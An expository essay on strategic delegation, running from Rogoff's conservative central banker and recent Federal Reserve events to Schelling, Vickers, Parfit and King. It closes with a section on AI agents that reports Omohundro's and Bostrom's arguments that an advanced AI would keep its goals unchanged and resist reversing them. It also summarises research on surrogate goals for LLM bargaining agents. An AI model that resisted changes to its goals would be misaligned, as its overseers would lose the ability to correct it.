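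Independence and conservatism are easy to confuse because researchers often measure them together. Debelle and Fischer point out that a bank scores as more independent on many indices if the law requires it to put stable prices first. They distinguish the freedom to choose goals from the freedom to choose how to reach them. New Zealand's central bank had only the second kind, since a contract with the government set its goals. In the model, delegation reduces the inflation bias only if the banker puts more weight on stable inflation than society does and the government cannot freely overrule the banker.

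### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, laws and courts can make it harder for a president to override the central bank. President Donald Trump has long demanded lower interest rates. In August 2025 he told Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that he was removing her because of allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". Cook sued, and the lower courts kept her in office while the case continued.

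On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that protection in place by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that the restriction on dismissals is constitutional, that a governor is entitled to notice and a hearing before being dismissed, and that judges can review the president's reasons. It did not fully define "cause" or decide whether Trump may ultimately dismiss Cook. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

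Congress could remove this legal barrier by deleting the words "for cause" from the statute, which is McCallum's objection in practice, but it would have to pass a law to do so. The president can also try again to dismiss Cook, this time with the proper procedure. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has declined to appear in December before an administration committee considering her dismissal, because she regards the outcome as predetermined. The attempt to dismiss her has already been held up for more than fifteen months, longer than the yearly wage bargain in the model. Cook was still voting in October 2026, and Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, reports that she used her vote to press for higher interest rates.

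Trump had more freedom over the choice of chairman. His appointee, Kevin Warsh, took over in May 2026. As a candidate Warsh had often suggested that the Fed could cut rates, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026). On 16 September the Fed's rate-setting committee instead voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter point, to between 3.75% and 4%. Inflation had been above the 2% target for nearly six years, according to Irwin's *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (2026). Trump had threatened to cut off trade with many countries unless rates came down, but after the rise he said he stood by Warsh. Goddard (2026), in *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump's Ire*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that Warsh had "for now" reset relations with the White House.

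Reputation seems to have mattered as well as law. In July, after tough talk about inflation, the Fed left its rate unchanged with little explanation, and investors pushed up long-term interest rates in response. By September, another pause would have looked like giving in to the president. Warsh's record also supports Canzoneri's doubt, since his statements as a candidate were a poor guide to what he did. Investors were still learning what to expect from Warsh even after the rise. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) attributes that day's fall in share prices to the gap between the Fed's forecasts and his tougher remarks.

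These events show legal and reputational frictions at work, but they do not test Rogoff's theorem, because Trump did not set out to appoint someone who disliked inflation more than he did. The rate rise also does not show how much weight Warsh puts on inflation, since a banker with the same weights as society might also have raised rates after inflation had been above target for so long.

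## Choosing an agent or successor with different goals

Rogoff's argument is one example of a wider pattern. An agent can achieve its own goals better by letting someone with different goals make its decisions, because other people respond to what they expect that person to do. Once they have responded, the agent is usually tempted to take the decision back.

### Schelling's delegates

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described two ways an agent can strengthen a bargainer's position. The agent may carry instructions that are visibly hard to change. If a company's directors have authorised $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months, the seller must take that price or lose the sale. The agent may also have different incentives from the bargainer. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect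 in later cases.

Schelling also saw how such a commitment could fail. Suppose a buyer who values the house at $20,000 promises a third person $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. The seller can offer that person a small sum to release the buyer, so the commitment holds only if the third person is hard to reach.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) also discussed delegates chosen for their character, such as "a military commander of known motivation". With such a commander in charge, a response is credible even if the government itself would shrink from it. Schelling illustrated this with a game in which Column moves first and Row replies, unless Row has irreversibly handed the reply to a delegate.

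| Reply | Column has chosen I | Column has chosen II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i | Row 5, Column 3, delegate 2 | Row 0, Column 2, delegate 1 |
| ii | Row 0, Column 4, delegate 1 | Row 1, Column 5, delegate 0 |

If Row replies in person, Row will answer I with i and II with ii, so Column chooses II and gets 5, leaving Row with 1. The delegate prefers i in either case, so Column can get only 3 from I or 2 from II. Column therefore chooses I, and Row gets 5. Even if the delegate's 2 comes out of that, Row keeps 3.

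The delegate in Schelling's game never has to do anything that Row would regret. Row would dislike the delegate's reply of i to II, but Column never chooses II. Rogoff's banker has to set inflation every year and responds to each shock less fully than the government would like, so delegation has a recurring drawback in monetary policy that it lacks in Schelling's game.

### Two firms and their managers

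John Vickers applied Schelling's idea to firms in 1985. His paper, reprinted as *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989), pointed out that firms that try to maximize profit do not always earn the most. A monopolist that cares only about profit will accommodate a new competitor, because a price war would cost more. The competitor knows this and enters. A manager who enjoys price wars would keep the competitor out, and the owner would earn more.

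The same thing can happen between two established firms, A and B, that sell an identical product. Suppose the price exceeds the unit cost by 1 − qA − qB, where qA and qB are the firms' outputs and 1 is the amount by which the first customer's willingness to pay exceeds the unit cost. Each firm's profit is its output times this margin. If both firms maximise profit, each produces half the difference between 1 and the other's output, so both produce ⅓ and earn about 0.111.

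Suppose A's owner hires a manager who acts as if costs were lower by d, and B knows this. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that an owner can produce this behaviour by paying the manager partly for sales. The manager raises output to (1 + 2d)/3, and B, expecting this, cuts its own to (1 − d)/3. A's profit is then (1 − d)(1 + 2d)/9, which is largest when d is ¼. If both owners hire such managers, the best d for each is ⅕.

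| Who hires an aggressive manager | Output of A | Output of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both owners would be better off if neither hired such a manager. But an owner who went back to maximizing profit alone while the other kept an aggressive manager would earn only 0.071, so neither wants to stop. Only customers gain, because total output rises from 0.667 to 0.8. The result depends on how firms compete, since Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices, owners want less aggressive managers, and both firms can profit from that.

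Wage setters in Rogoff's model do not appoint a delegate of their own, because each only wants to forecast inflation correctly and none is large enough to influence the bank. No opposing delegate therefore cancels the gain from a conservative banker. A single union that bargained for a whole country might behave differently. Schelling noted in 1956 that union officials sometimes stir up their members before a negotiation so that the other side can see the officials cannot settle for less.

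### Instructions that nobody else can see

Once B has cut its output to 0.25, A's owner would like the manager to produce 0.375 instead of 0.5, which would raise A's profit from 0.125 to 0.141. If B cannot see the manager's contract, the owner can write it from the start so that the manager produces 0.375. B will expect this and produce more than 0.25. The only outputs at which neither firm wants to change are again ⅓ each, so the owner gains nothing by secretly instructing the manager to be aggressive.

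Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached this conclusion for games in general, provided everyone knows that two conditions hold. First, a contract must exist that solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as effort and risk. Second, the owner and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner writes only to deal with effort or risk may also commit the agent, even if outsiders never read them.

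Outsiders may also draw conclusions from somebody's decision to hire an agent. In an example from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), one player proposes how to split $6 and can offer the other either $1 or $5. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who decides in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. But if the responder visibly pays an agent to decide, under a contract the proposer cannot see, the proposer may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who accepts $1, since that offer was available without one. The proposer then concludes that the contract must reward the agent for refusing $1, and offers $5. This works only if the proposer interprets the hiring as deliberate and the responder cannot rewrite the contract afterwards.

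Koçkesen and Ok list monetary policy among the fields that have used Schelling's idea, but their argument about hidden contracts is hard to apply to central banks. A country with a central bank has to appoint somebody to run it, so wage setters learn very little from the appointment alone, and Canzoneri's doubt about the banker's real preferences remains. A law that makes the bank independent is closer to the visible hiring of an agent, because a government that meant to choose inflation itself would have little reason to pass such a law.

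### Changing one's own dispositions

A person who has no one to delegate to may try to become a different kind of agent. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined an armed robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the family whether or not the man gives in. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats and torture no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee.

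Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, but he insisted that the acts remain irrational even if it was useful to become someone who would perform them. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) rejected this, and their disagreement closely resembles the one over Newcomb's problem.

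Another of Parfit's examples shows how such a disposition can go wrong. Two people who cannot deceive each other share an island. One of them always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would destroy the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the bomb's owner forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the owner sets off the bomb, killing them both. It was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition, because the risk was small and slavery was wretched, but Parfit thought that acting on it was plainly irrational.

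Rogoff could avoid such extremes with a finite weight on inflation, since even a mildly conservative banker lowers expected inflation a little. The islander has no middle course, because if he is disposed to give in to the bomb in order to survive, the bomb's owner can enslave him again.

Delegating to another person avoids one of Parfit's difficulties. He suggested that people who had to change their beliefs about what is rational might need a hypnotist, who would also have to make them forget why they had wanted the change. A government that appoints a conservative central banker can remember why it did so, and the banker can act rationally on their own preferences.

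### Binding one's successors

Governments also face successors they did not choose. In *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, King (2004) argued that committing those successors to a monetary strategy is both impossible and undesirable. It is impossible because no outside authority can hold a whole society to its earlier decisions in the way that courts can enforce a private contract. Appointing a conservative banker or writing the bank a contract therefore only shifts the problem to whether later governments will keep the arrangement, as McCallum had also argued.

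King thought commitment undesirable because nobody can list all the situations that may arise, or say in advance what people will learn from them. He recalled a debate at the US Constitutional Convention over whether Congress should have the power to issue paper money. George Mason had "a mortal hatred to paper money", but he would not tie the legislature's hands because he could not foresee every emergency.

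The claim that commitment is impossible is too strong if it includes temporary commitment. King cites Persson and Tabellini as showing that a long enough delay can be sufficient, a point Rogoff had made in 1986. He also accepts that a law or constitution may make it harder to take the bank's powers away. The argument from ignorance is harder to answer, because it would apply even if perfect commitment were available. It is a stronger objection to fixed rules than to delegation, and King recommends delegating to an institution that both makes the decisions and learns how to make them better.

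### Artificial agents

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system would normally try to keep its goals unchanged. A system that values books would not turn itself into one that enjoys burning them, because it would judge the change by its present goals and foresee that its future self would destroy books. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. The same reasoning applies to any successor that the system builds.

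Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed strategic exceptions. Omohundro suggested that a system might add a desire for costly revenge to its goals and reveal this to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. In Bostrom's example, a system adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets potential partners verify the change, so that they will trust it to honor agreements. Both exceptions follow Schelling's logic and fail if the other party does not believe the goals have changed.

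Omohundro's vengeful system gains at its opponent's expense, as A's owner does in the duopoly. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way for delegates with altered objectives to leave every party at least as well off, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. An outcome is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the delegates would have played the original game, so the parties do not need to agree on a forecast of that play.

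A surrogate goal is the simplest example. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice tells Bob's AI agent she will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same, and the threat is just as likely to make the agent give in, but Bob isn't harmed if she carries it out.

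They tested how well language models could adopt this goal in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equivalent threat to burn money. Simple instructions worked badly. Further training on examples made the models respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way. So did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh session that doesn't mention the surrogate goal.

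The models also faced 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed their choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while further training changed them by about 9%. The experiments used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and did not test whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal.

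More recent work changes the game instead of the delegates' objectives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. One player also has an option that no sensible player would choose by default, but that gives the two of them more in total. The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" only as tokens, and then to take real actions and make payments that turn each original payoff v into ½v + 2½. If both choose "dare", each now gets −2, and a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3. Since every payoff has changed by the same formula, the players have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve, and no outcome is worse for either of them.

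Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than altered objectives did. But when several improvements were available, altered objectives tended to leave the players less to disagree about.

Safe Pareto improvements resemble Rogoff's banker less closely. They keep the strategic situation the same but make its outcomes less harmful, whereas a conservative banker helps by changing what wage setters do. Rogoff's design also benefits society only on average, and after some shocks society would have done better under discretion.

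### Four conditions

Rogoff's mechanism works best when others can see the delegate's goals, nobody can remove the delegate after those others have responded, the delegate's goals differ from the principal's only in a known and limited way, and unforeseen events do not cause too much harm. Schelling, Parfit, Omohundro and Bostrom did not compare their cases with Rogoff's, so the assessments below are an interpretation of their work.

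| Case | Visible goals | No recall | Known, limited difference | Surprises affordable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative banker | Partly, from a career | For a time, by law | Yes in the model | If shocks are moderate |
| Aggressive manager | Only with a public contract | Doubtful, since owners can renegotiate | Yes | Usually |
| Parfit's threat-ignorer | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Known, but without limit | No |
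| Agent with a surrogate goal | Untested | Depends on its owner | Nearly, in tests | Probably |
| AI system that changes its final goals | Hard to prove | Yes | Uncertain | Perhaps not |

Surrogate goals have a similar override problem. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like to switch the goal off, because his agent could then refuse her without making him worse off. If Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. Bob's agent therefore needs protection from his interference, just as the central bank needs protection from the government's.

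An autonomous agent can provide some of that protection. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes behavioural experiments in which people handed their decisions to such agents and could not change course during the game. Delegating worked as a commitment and reduced the effect of emotional reactions to other players' actions.

But the harder it is to recall a delegate, the more harm an unforeseen event can do. A government can choose someone else when a central banker's term ends. An AI system that had changed its final goals for strategic reasons might never change them back. Omohundro's argument implies that it would try to preserve the new goals even after the reason for adopting them had gone.
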